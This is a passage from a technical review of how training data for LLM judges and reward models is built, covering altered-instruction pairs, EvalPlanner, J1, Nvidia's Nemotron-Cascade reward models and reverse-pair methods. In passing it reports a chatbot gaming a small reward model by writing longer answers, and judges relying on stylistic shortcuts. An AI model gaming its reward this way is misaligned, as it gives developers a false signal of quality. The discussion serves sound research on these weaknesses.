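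Zhang and colleagues traced this shortcut by grouping documents by similarity of meaning. They found that 24% of the plainly written negatives were isolated in clusters containing only such negatives. These were usually generic background text, while the negatives that clustered with real documents more often named a wrong person or date. When each negative was meant to break one requirement, only 3% were isolated.

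They also tracked each negative's influence during training. Early on, a plainly written negative had 1.3 times as much weight in the training objective as a found one. Late in training, it had less than a hundredth as much, because the retriever had learned to reject it. The written negatives still produced large updates to the model, but those updates did less and less to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

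The training correction in the last row of the table targets this shortcut. It spreads the written negatives' similarity scores over a wider range and keeps their combined weight in proportion to their number, which makes it harder to tell from a score where a document came from. On TriviaQA, the full method scored 59.0. One-requirement negatives without the correction scored 57.6, and plainly written negatives with it scored 57.1, both slightly better than the 56.8 for found negatives alone.

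There is also a little evidence on which requirement to break. By default, the negatives came from the start of the model's list of requirements, which gave a TriviaQA score of 59.0. Taking them from the end, where the finer constraints tend to be, raised the score to 59.8, and choosing them at random gave 59.5. Using ten written negatives per query instead of three raised the score to 60.7. Variety seems to help at least as much as choosing the right requirement, though differences this small may not appear in other settings.

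### How far this carries over to judges

Meta's judge did not collapse as in the retrieval experiment. It improved, even though all its training answers were machine-written, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. OffsetBias's off-topic pairs are closer to the retrieval experiment because GPT-4 always wrote the rejected answer, which is another reason to mix them with other data.

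Like the *AIR* experiment, the study suggests that each source should supply answers with both labels. The Huawei method ensures this by requiring the new answer to have the opposite label from the original on the criterion. If the original labels are balanced, knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help the judge predict the label.

A judge also reads the request and the answers together, while a retriever compresses each text separately, so a judge is better placed to notice a single broken requirement. The two should also treat wrong answers differently. A document that gives a wrong answer is still on topic for a search engine, so the prompt for writing negatives forbade any answer to the query, even an incorrect one. For a judge, though, a confident wrong answer to the right question is one of the most useful things to reject. The ban on answers probably led some of the documents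 to break more than one requirement, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

They also tested only one small retriever and used negatives from only one language model, so the size of the gains doesn't predict how much judges would improve. The list of requirements is the most useful part to borrow. The request about bread requires that the subject is bread dough, that the answer explains why it rises, and that it stays under 100 words. A builder could break one of these requirements to get x′, then have a model check the off-target answer against all three. The 95-word answer written for a 150-word limit would meet all of them, so the builder would know to discard the pair.

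The cluster test also has a simple equivalent, which is to hide the instructions and train a small model to pick the chosen answer in each pair. If the model does much better than 50% on new pairs, the answers differ in some way that a judge could exploit without reading the instructions.

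## 2025: the same pairs in judges trained to reason

In 2025, researchers at Meta trained two more judges on the Self-Taught Evaluator's pairs, changing the training but leaving the pairs almost as they were. Saha and colleagues released EvalPlanner in January, and a partly overlapping team released J1 in May. Both judges also trained on mathematics pairs that involve no altered instructions. Saha and colleagues tested each kind of pair separately, which makes it easier to tell what the altered instructions contributed and what came from better training.

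### EvalPlanner: a plan before the verdict

EvalPlanner's training set has 17,588 pairs that Wang and colleagues had built by altering WildChat requests. Another 4,141 pairs contain natural mistakes. Each of these has a correct and an incorrect attempt by Mixtral at a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers.

Math problems don't need altered instructions because the known answer shows which attempt is worse. An attempt with a natural mistake is also good practice for a judge, since it addresses the right question and goes wrong somewhere in the working. An answer to an altered problem may contain no error, so a judge could reject it just by noticing that its numbers differ from those in the question.

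Natural mistakes have drawbacks too. They yield no pair when Mixtral always or never solves a problem, and an attempt with faulty reasoning counts as correct if its final number is right. They also require a known answer, which a request like "help me word this complaint" doesn't have. Saha and colleagues therefore kept the altered instructions for general requests.

Training starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

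1. The model reads the request without the answers and writes five plans for judging them. For the question about the 9:40 train, a plan might be to work out the arrival time, check each answer against it, and then compare the explanations.
2. The model reads the two answers and carries out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. This gives 40 judgments of one pair.
3. A program compares each verdict with the constructed label. For each plan and order, it matches every judgment that reached the right verdict with every judgment that reached the wrong one. Three right and one wrong give three matches. If no judgment is right, the program drops the request.
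4. The model learns to imitate one correct judgment per request. It then learns to prefer the right judgment in each match, through direct preference optimization.

The first cycle used 5,000 requests, half from each source. The remaining requests went into a second cycle of preference optimization, with new judgments from the improved model.

Unlike the original Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner also learns from wrong judgments. This made a large difference in an experiment with 2,500 mathematics pairs and no altered instructions. Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% on RewardBench (the public leaderboard's figure; Wang and colleagues reported 82.2%). Training it to give only a verdict raised the score to 86.2%, and training it to imitate correct judgments raised it to 86.8%. When it also learned to contrast correct judgments with wrong ones, it scored 90.5%.

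Saha and colleagues present this as training both the plans and their execution. But in their paper's formula, the two judgments in each match share a plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the preference objective. Contrasting the two judgments therefore teaches the judge to carry out a plan, and any improvement in planning must come from the imitation step or as a side effect.

More judgments per pair also helped more than additional pairs did. With the same 2,500 mathematics pairs, sampling five plans and eight executions instead of three plans and four executions raised the score from 88.8% to 90.5%. Increasing the training set from 5,000 mixed pairs to all 22,000 in a single cycle raised it only from 92.3% to 92.5%. About nine in ten of the added pairs came from altered instructions. Adding the same pairs in a second cycle, with new judgments, raised the score by 1.6 points to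 a final 93.9%.

### Altered requests against mathematics problems

The comparison that best isolates the effect of the pairs used 2,500 requests from each source and kept the seed model and training the same. The scores are from RewardBench.

| Training pairs | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 70B Llama 3.1 seed model) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
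| 2,500 from altered WildChat requests | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| 2,500 from mathematics problems | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 |

The averages are practically equal. The judge trained with altered instructions scored 3.1 points higher on Chat Hard and 1.6 higher on Safety, while the one trained with mathematics scored 4.1 higher on Reasoning. Each source helped most on the test items that resemble it, as one would expect. Half of Chat Hard consists of off-target answers, and Reasoning includes mathematics.

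The mathematics pairs' large effect on Chat Hard is more surprising. They raised accuracy there by 9.6 points, about three quarters of the 12.7-point gain from altered instructions. A judge can evidently become much better at rejecting off-target answers without training on them. The remaining 3.1-point advantage of altered instructions is about 14 of Chat Hard's 456 pairs, in a single run.

Altered instructions had looked far more important in 2024, when Wang and colleagues' judges scored 12 points higher on Chat Hard after training on them than after training on school mathematics. Those experiments used an older seed model and easier mathematics, and the judge did not learn from its wrong judgments. Any of these differences could explain why mathematics pairs did so much better in 2025.

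The two kinds of pair seem to complement each other. The judge trained on 2,500 of each scored 92.3%, nearly two points more than judges trained on either kind alone. The mixture was also twice as large as either set alone, but adding another 17,000 pairs in the same cycle made almost no difference, so the variety probably mattered more than the number of pairs.

### Where the gains stop

RewardBench contains many items that resemble the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs. Saha and colleagues also tested the judge on three collections that don't resemble those pairs. All scores in the table except those for RewardBench are position-consistent accuracies.

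| Judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | FollowBenchEval (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 84.0 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 90.0 | 73.6 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.1 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 56.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 69.5 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.3 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 65.4 | 56.6 |

Saha and colleagues don't name the seed model of the Self-Taught Evaluator they tested. Its RewardBench score of 90.0% is higher than any in the original paper, so it was probably the version that Meta released in October 2024, which starts from Llama 3.1. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is the right baseline. If the tested judge started from Llama 3 instead, these comparisons understate or overstate the gain from training by an unknown amount.

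The gain of 8.7 points on RM-Bench is the best evidence that the Self-Taught Evaluator learned more than how to spot off-target answers, because RM-Bench pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points on pairs where the wrong answer was better presented and by 7.0 points on pairs where the right answer was better presented. The OffsetBias reward model had improved only on the first kind. In this evaluation, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so some of the gain may come from verdicts that are more consistent when the order changes.

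The 2.4-point gain on FollowBenchEval is about five of the 205 pairs, and it disappears as the requests get more complicated. The judge was about two points ahead of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on requests with one or two constraints, but 6 points behind on requests with five (with only about 40 pairs at each level). The off-target answers in Meta's pairs usually fail the request as a whole, so they give the judge little practice at noticing when an answer meets four constraints but breaks the fifth.

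On JudgeBench, the Self-Taught Evaluator judged about seven fewer of the 350 pairs correctly than the untrained model. Both answers in a pair address the same question, so the judge can't separate them by paying closer attention to the request and has to find the error. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 57.1% on mathematics and from 50.0% to 38.1% on coding. These parts of the test are small, but the results provide no evidence that training on altered reasoning requests made the judge better at checking reasoning.

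EvalPlanner's results on JudgeBench depended heavily on the starting model. The same recipe raised Llama 3.1's score by 0.6 points and Llama 3.3's by 8.0, although the two models scored about the same before training. Perhaps Llama 3.3 could already solve more of the problems but didn't use that ability when judging until it was trained to. The altered instructions can't teach a judge to solve the problems, and the mathematics pairs may only help it use the ability it already has.

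### J1: the label as a checkable answer

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, so reinforcement learning can reward correct solutions without human graders. Nobody can write such a program for poems. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by rewarding the judge's verdict instead of the poem. The judge compares a poem that answers the original request with one that answers an altered request. The first is labeled as better, so a program can check the judge's choice of "A" or "B" as easily as it can check a number.

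J1 trained on about 22,000 pairs, 17,000 from WildChat and 5,000 from MATH, made in the same way as EvalPlanner's. It used two rewards:

- **Correct verdict:** 1 if the judge picks the answer labelled better, otherwise 0.
- **Correct in both orders:** 1 only if the judge picks that answer both when it comes first and when it comes second, otherwise 0.

The reinforcement learning method, called GRPO, compares several judgments of the same pair. J1 writes five, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

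advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

If three of the five verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.6. The right judgments get an advantage of about +0.8 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get about −1.2 and become less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the pair has no effect on that step.

GRPO thus filters the pairs as it goes. If each judgment agrees with the label with probability p, the chance that the five verdicts differ is

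1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

This is 23% for an easy pair with p = 0.95, 5% for a pair with a clearly false label and p = 0.01, and 94% for a tie with p = 0.5. Pairs with two equally good answers, the most likely source of false labels, therefore influence training the most, at least until the judge finds some feature that predicts their labels.

Rewarding the judge only when it is correct in both orders helps with some of these ties. A judge that settles a tie by choosing the first answer matches the label in only one order, so it gets no reward. The rule doesn't help when the judge settles the tie by an irrelevant difference in the text, as with the pair Meta printed about a percentage "difference" and a percentage "increase".

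Even so, position bias remained. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues built to compare reward models, includes pairs of right and wrong answers. On these pairs, the 70-billion-parameter J1 picked the right answer 72.9% of the time in one order and 72.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on only 61.2% of the pairs, and it changed its verdict on 21.9% when the order was swapped.

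Whitehouse and colleagues also used the pairs to train a judge that sees one answer at a time and gives it a score from 0 to 10, which the Self-Taught Evaluator could not do. The data doesn't include correct scores, so the judge scores the two answers in a pair separately and earns a reward if the chosen answer's score is higher.

A judge that scores each answer separately can't favour an answer for coming first, but it can give both the same score. At 70 billion parameters, it scored the right answer higher on 65.0% of the PPE pairs and tied on 13.7%. The judge that compares the two answers got 61.2% of the pairs right in both orders. In an earlier version of the paper, averaging 32 scores per answer raised the separate-scoring judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE as a whole, which also includes human votes.

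### What the training added, and what the pairs added

J1 and EvalPlanner share seed models and nearly all of their data, so the difference between them comes mostly from the training method. The 8B judges start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70B judges from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Test | 8B untrained (%) | 8B EvalPlanner (%) | 8B J1 (%) | 70B untrained (%) | 70B EvalPlanner (%) | 70B J1 (%) |
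|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Its Chat Hard category | 46.1 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 77.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Its Reasoning category | 74.7 | 79.3 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 94.9 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
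| PPE | 55.6 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| Average of the five tests | 48.3 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

Reinforcement learning added 5.7 points to EvalPlanner's average at 8B and 1.8 points at 70B. On JudgeBench and PPE, EvalPlanner's training had left the 8B judge slightly worse than the untrained model. J1 and EvalPlanner used the same pairs, so J1's gain of 9.7 points on JudgeBench must come largely from how it trained on them.

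On Chat Hard, by contrast, training on the pairs made much more difference than the choice of method. Accuracy rose by 34 to 38 points at 8B and by 12 or 13 at 70B. This gain is the part of the improvement most plausibly due to the data, and Chat Hard is the test that most resembles the altered instructions. But the altered instructions don't account for all of the gain, because mathematics pairs alone had raised Chat Hard accuracy by nearly 10 points in Saha and colleagues' experiment.

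The FollowBenchEval results are harder to interpret. Both methods added between 13 and 18 points, while the Self-Taught Evaluator, trained only on altered instructions, had gained 2.4 over Llama 3.1. The extra gain could come from the mathematics pairs, from learning to write a plan or reason at length, or from both, and these judges' FollowBenchEval scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

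PPE gives a further hint because its right and wrong answers come from five existing tests. The 70B J1 gained the most on the mathematics problems, 12.9 points, although mathematics supplied less than a quarter of the training pairs. It gained 5.0 on IFEval, which checks precise instructions such as a required word count. The 8B J1 gained 7.1 on mathematics and only 1.2 on IFEval. If altered instructions taught a judge to check everything a request asks for, one would expect a clearer gain on IFEval.

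J1's RewardBench scores are slightly inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its accuracy on that benchmark, while Saha and colleagues used separate validation pairs. The RM-Bench comparison may also favour J1 by mixing two measures. Both papers give the 70B EvalPlanner 82.1%, but Saha and colleagues describe the figure as position-consistent accuracy, while Whitehouse and colleagues describe their RM-Bench scores as accuracy in a single random order. If J1's 82.7% is single-order accuracy, which is the easier measure, J1 may actually be behind EvalPlanner.

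The recipe helped less when the seed model already reasoned well. Qwen3-32B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, averaged 77.3% on the five tests without training as a judge. The best version of J1, trained both to compare answers and to score them one at a time, raised this to 80.8%. The score rose by 7.1 points on FollowBenchEval, or about 15 pairs, and by 0.6 points on JudgeBench, or two pairs.

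### Judges from late 2025 and 2026

J1's basic reward has become standard. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) says the dominant way to train judges is to reward the final verdict when it matches the label. It also points out that this gives every word of the judge's reasoning the same credit, including any part that applied the wrong standard. Constructed and human labels share this weakness. A written explanation of why one answer is better could correct it, but a reward based on the verdict alone doesn't use the explanation.

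The labels now come from many sources. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge that can use tools on about 26,000 pairs. Some have human labels. For the rest, programs compare answers with known solutions or test whether they obey explicit instructions. These instruction tests give the judge practice with precise constraints, which the WildChat pairs lack. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplies the preferences for roughly 164,000 training examples. A developer who trusts a strong judge can have it label ordinary answers instead of constructing worse ones, but the new judge will then learn the strong judge's mistakes.

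*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which Whitehouse and colleagues list as follow-up work to J1 on their 2026 conference poster, uses a judge, trained by reinforcement learning, to reward another model. Results improved when the judge trained on answers sampled from the model it would later reward. Answers to altered instructions suit that job poorly, because a capable model seldom answers the wrong question and more often makes smaller mistakes.

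*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also labels answers according to how they were made, but does not alter the request. It trains one model to set difficult tasks and another to solve them. The solver's answer is labelled better than the task-setter's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is labelled better than the solver's single attempt. Both labels are reasonable on average but can be wrong for a particular pair, for example when the task-setter gives the better answer. With an altered instruction, a developer can inspect the two requests to see whether the label should hold.

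### Altering the answer, for images and single scores

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used much of the Self-Taught Evaluator's procedure for judges of images, but altered the answers. The model describes a picture and then rewrites a description with wrong details, such as a different number, colour or position. This corrupts the answer directly, but the result partly resembles an off-target answer. A caption that calls a blue bus red would be a good caption for another picture, so the judge has to look at the image to reject it.

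The judge's own reasoning then becomes training data if it reaches the constructed label with the two answers shown in either order. The share of data that passed this filter grew from 19% to 43% over the rounds of training. After four rounds, a small Llama model improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of images, but only from 49.9% to 53.9% on a second test, Multimodal RewardBench. Safety scores hardly changed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful answers in the training pairs.

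Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of two ways to label questions with short answers. One used the known correct answer. The other sampled 16 answers, treated the most common one as right, and paired it with a different one. Although the most common answer is sometimes wrong, the majority labels gave results 8.6% better on visual reasoning and 9.5% better on questions about images. This was partly because more of the majority-labeled pairs passed the judge's filter. When the researchers cut the majority-labeled set to the size of the other, its advantage shrank but did not vanish. For this small judge, at least, a larger set with some false labels was better than a smaller, cleaner one. Strict checks on altered instructions could also do more harm than good if they discard many sound pairs.

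Lin and colleagues also found that a judge could reach the correct label through faulty reasoning. In one example, the judge picked the right answer because of its style and missed a copying error in the other answer.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* names the Self-Taught Evaluator as the closest earlier work. The Huawei team used a separate model as the checker, instead of relying on the judge's own agreement, because earlier research had found independent checkers more reliable. The team also trained Qwen3-8B only on comparisons between the paired answers. Its average score for marking single answers rose only from 74.5 to 75.9, compared with 87.9 after training on single labelled answers.

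Adding close pairs to labelled answers had helped, but using them in place of labelled answers worked very badly. J1's scoring judge did learn from pairs alone, but its reward depended on the scores it gave to separate answers, so its training matched its later task. The Huawei judge was trained to choose between two answers and then had to mark single answers.

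## 2025 and 2026: production reward models, and pairs that reverse with the instruction

In December 2025, Nvidia released Nemotron-Cascade, a family of open reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron-Cascade* how the company trained them through several stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a reward model scored answers to general requests, and some of its training pairs followed the OffsetBias recipe.

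### Nvidia's 82,000 pairs

The reward model learned from 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3, both annotated by humans. The remaining 36,000 or so came from Nvidia's own sources. Some of these use altered instructions, but the paper doesn't give their number. To make them, the team followed OffsetBias's method for altering an instruction and its yes/no question for checking whether the new one asked for something else. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the slightly off-topic x′. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a later and stronger version, wrote the rejected answer by responding to x′, and the older DeepSeek-V3 wrote the chosen answer to x.

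The team wanted the stronger model to supply the bad answers because the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. It tried several combinations of models before settling on these two, but published no scores for the others. Two versions of one model probably write more alike than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote many of the answers in OffsetBias, so it should be harder to pick out the bad answer by its style.

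Nvidia's researchers also inspected rewrites by hand and judged them to be high quality, but gave no error rate. Their yes/no question has the same weakness as the one in OffsetBias, because it doesn't cover the answers.

The team also tried direct corruption, asking strong models for subtly wrong answers to the original request. Nvidia reports only that this was unsuccessful, without describing its prompts or what went wrong. OffsetBias had got useful pairs this way, so Nvidia's prompts may have been at fault.

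### The reward model's scores, and the missing ablation

Nvidia trained reward models of four sizes on the data, all starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Size of the reward model | Overall (%) | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
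| 32B | 93.6 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72B | 95.2 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

Chat Hard is the weakest category at every size, even though half of it consists of off-target answers.

Nvidia never tested the effect of the off-topic pairs separately. Its ablations change the starting model, and none removes part of the data. An earlier Nvidia reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 alone, had scored 88.8%. The six-point gain since then could come from a better starting model, HelpSteer3 or the generated pairs, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

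The smaller reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality. When the team used the 7B reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot earned higher rewards by writing longer answers, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, was substantially lower once the scoring corrected for style. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable. Both reward models were trained on the same 82,000 pairs, so whatever the off-topic pairs contributed, it wasn't enough to stop a small model from favoring style.

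Precise constraints remained a problem even for the largest reward model. Using it to train the Nemotron models improved them on nearly every test except IFEval. Nvidia partly blames the reward model, which favoured qualities people like even when they conflicted with a strict constraint.

### Do reward models read the request?

A direct way to test whether a reward model takes the request into account is to keep an answer fixed and change the request above it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did this as part of a study of how reward models select training data. It scored each answer under its own request and under four others picked at random. A model that ignored the request would score the answer highest under the correct request 20% of the time.

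Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so for 88 to 99% of the answers. On a similar set of answers, the Nvidia reward model Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B reached 99%. Its name and size suggest it is the one from Nemotron-Cascade. As a control, the researchers replaced the answers with a stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help."). Accuracy then fell to chance, so the scores had depended on how well each answer fit the request, and not just on the request itself.

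A model can learn this much without training on altered instructions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the very small Qwen3-0.6B on HelpSteer2's ratings of ordinary answers, and in each of five runs it ranked the right request first for 95 to 97% of answers.

Related requests were harder for the reward models to tell from the original than random ones. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write three related requests for each original, all asking for something else, much like x′. For five of the six reward models, an answer's score fell only 52 to 71% as much under a related request as under a random one. For the sixth, Tulu-3, it fell little in both cases. The table shows how often the six models gave an answer a higher score under the right request than under three other kinds of variant.

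| Request shown in place of the real one | Right request scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| A request from a different domain | 97–99 |
| A larger question that includes the original | 90–95 |
| A sub-question of the original | 69–79 |

The results in the last row are less bad than they look, because a good answer to a whole question usually answers each part of it. A high score for that answer under the sub-question therefore isn't clearly a mistake. Neither test with related requests included the Nvidia model.

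Comparisons across requests are also weak because Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same instruction. Adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one request therefore doesn't affect its training. In the stock-reply control, two of the six models still scored the original request above its related requests 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so part of their apparent skill with related requests came from the requests themselves.

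### The shortcut that one-way pairs leave open

In the training pairs for OffsetBias, Meta's judges and Nemotron-Cascade, the off-target answer always loses. A judge can therefore ignore the instruction and learn to reject whatever the losing answers have in common, such as the style of DeepSeek-V3-0324 in Nvidia's pairs. Mixing in other data makes this shortcut less reliable but doesn't remove it.

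A more thorough remedy is to add the reverse pair. Let y be the normal answer to x, and y′ the off-target answer. In the usual pair, y is labeled the better answer to x. In the reverse pair, y′ is labeled the better answer to the altered instruction x′. For example, an explanation of blue light is preferred to one of red sunsets when the user asks why the sky is blue, and the preference reverses when the user asks about sunsets.

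Suppose a judge gives each answer a score s that depends on the answer alone. It gets the usual pair right if s(y) > s(y′), and the reverse pair right if s(y′) > s(y). Unless the scores are equal, exactly one of these is true, so the judge scores 50% whatever feature it uses. If the scores are equal, it has to guess and averages 50%. The same argument applies to judges that compare the answers directly and reason at length, because if the instruction doesn't affect the verdict, the judge has the same grounds for choosing in both cases, while the correct choice is different.

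The reverse pair also changes what training rewards. Let d = s(y) − s(y′), and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) be the Bradley–Terry probability that y wins. Training on the usual pair alone minimises −ln σ(d), which falls from 0.69 at d = 0 to 0.13 at d = 2, so the judge gains by relying on the feature. With both pairs, the quantity to minimise is

−ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d).

This is 1.39 at d = 0 and 2.25 at d = 2. An answer-only score now does best when it gives both answers the same value.

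The reverse pair takes almost no extra work to create because both answers already exist, but it also requires y to be wrong for x′. If x′ only loosens a requirement in x, y still satisfies x′ and the reverse label is false.

Reverse pairs force a judge to use the instruction, but not to read it carefully. In the sky example, a judge could get both pairs right by picking the answer that mentions evening only when the request contains the word "sunset", without checking either explanation. The two instructions therefore still need to be similar.

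### Earlier methods that vary the instruction

Researchers had already used changed instructions to train models that write answers. *Suri* (2024) trained Mistral-7B to follow instructions that call for long answers. These are hard to compare because so many aspects matter, so the researchers kept each answer the same and corrupted its instruction. They trained the model to make an answer more likely under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one. Each instruction had only one constraint, to reduce noise. A judge trained this way couldn't rely on the answer alone, since the answer never changes, but it might learn to recognize corrupted instructions.

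Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO* (input-output preference optimization), used two instructions and two answers together. The instructions differ in a few constraints, and the training objective prefers the matched combinations to the swapped ones. In the notation above, with r(x, y) as the score of an answer under an instruction, it maximises

σ( r(x, y) + r(x′, y′) − r(x, y′) − r(x′, y) ).

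Any part of the score that depends only on the answer, or only on the instruction, is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A model can therefore improve only by learning which answer goes with which instruction.

The Alibaba team also tried using the usual and reverse pairs as ordinary preferences, without the combined objective. On IFEval, Qwen2-7B scored 52.7% after standard preference training, 56.7% with pairs in both directions and 59.9% with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%, 77.9% and 78.2%. The standard run used separately built pairs, so the reversal may not explain the whole difference. On the team's own test of instructions with several constraints, pairs in both directions made no difference, while the full method scored about 1.5 points higher than standard training. The full method also needed twice the memory.

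*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) starts from whatever answers a model gives, which need not be perfect. It keeps the constraints an answer met and reverses those it failed, so that the answer becomes correct for the new instruction. For example, an answer that ignored a request for bullet points would fit a request to avoid them. The number of reversed constraints controls how far apart the two answers in a pair are.

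*RRM*, a 2025 paper by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, is the exception in training reward models. It adds answers borrowed from unrelated prompts to the training data. An answer that was chosen for its own prompt then also appears as the rejected answer for another, which weakens the shortcut of judging the answer alone. But unrelated answers are easy to reject by topic, and the *Poolwise* results suggest that reward models now do this well anyway.

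### Bidirectional Preference Synthesis

Wang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most complete experiment with reverse pairs in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS). They directly measured whether training on one-way pairs teaches a model to reject an answer regardless of the instruction, although they trained models that answer requests, not judges.

BPS reverses the usual order of work. Instead of altering an instruction and then answering it, the method begins with a failed answer and looks for an instruction that the answer satisfies:

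1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, answers 2,000 requests with checkable constraints three times each. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 meet some but not all of their constraints, and 2,428 meet at least half.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint about what went wrong, and the small model tries again. If the new answer meets every constraint, it becomes the chosen answer and the failed one the rejected answer. This gives 1,443 usual pairs.
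3. Gemini summarises what the failed answer does achieve. Answers with factual or logical errors, invented material, unsafe content or missing parts can't go further.
4. For the rest, Gemini writes a new request that the failed answer satisfies. It may not simply delete the broken constraints, and has to replace them with the language, format, length and content that the answer actually has.
5. A separate judge checks the result. Of 316 candidates, 282 pass and become reverse pairs.

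The rule against deleting constraints avoids a tie. Suppose the original request demanded two bullet points and the model wrote three. If the new request set no number, the corrected answer with two bullet points would satisfy both requests. If the new request demands three, the corrected answer no longer satisfies it.

The final check has five conditions. The new request must make sense on its own and must not ask for a copy of the failed answer. The failed answer must fully satisfy the new request, and must be coherent, truthful and safe. The corrected answer must be a clearly worse response to that request. This check is stricter than those in OffsetBias and Nemotron-Cascade because the judge compares both answers with the new request.

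In one case, the user asks which country has the world's largest clock and wants the reply in Ukrainian, with "grandfather" as its first word and a postscript. The model instead names the largest country by area. In Gemini's new request, the user asks for the largest country, in Ukrainian, with the greeting "Grandfather," at the start. Such changes of subject make up only 4% of the validated cases, which include a further set built with another model. Format or structure is involved in 54% of the cases, and 20% involve required or forbidden words.

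People agreed with the reverse labels. Three annotators judged each of 200 cases held out of training, seeing only the new request and the two answers in random order. The majority preferred the failed answer in 99% of cases. The annotators found 91% of the requests natural and judged that the failed answer satisfied the request in 93.5% of cases. These last two figures were lower for cases built with Kimi-K2.6 than for those built with Gemini.

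### One-way training comes close to the 50% limit

The team trained Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimization, once on the usual pairs alone and once with the 282 reverse pairs added. This method turns an answering model into an implicit reward model. Its score for an answer is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The researchers divided the score by the answer's length and checked which answer came out ahead in 146 new cases. The last column averages the two directions.

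| Training pairs | Right under the original request (%) | Right under the new request (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pairs only | 99.3 | 6.8 | 53.1 |
| With 282 usual pairs repeated | 99.3 | 6.8 | 53.1 |
| With 282 pairs from mechanically changed constraints | 95.9 | 32.9 | 64.4 |
| With 282 BPS reverse pairs | 100.0 | 62.3 | 81.2 |

A model that ignored the request would average exactly 50%. After one-way training, the model averaged 53%, although it scored 99.3% on the usual pairs, an excellent result in any ordinary test. It had mostly learned that certain answers were bad regardless of the request.

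Adding the 282 reverse pairs raised accuracy under the new request considerably. Repeating usual pairs did not, so the effect isn't due to having more data. Across three training runs, accuracy averaged 8.0% without reverse pairs and 65.5% with them. On 151 cases that Kimi-K2.6 had built and checked, it rose from 9.3% to 61.6%. But the reverse pairs only partly fixed the problem. The right answer's average lead was only 0.01 under the new requests, compared with 0.29 under the original ones, so the model often scored the two answers almost equally.

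### Effects on the answers themselves

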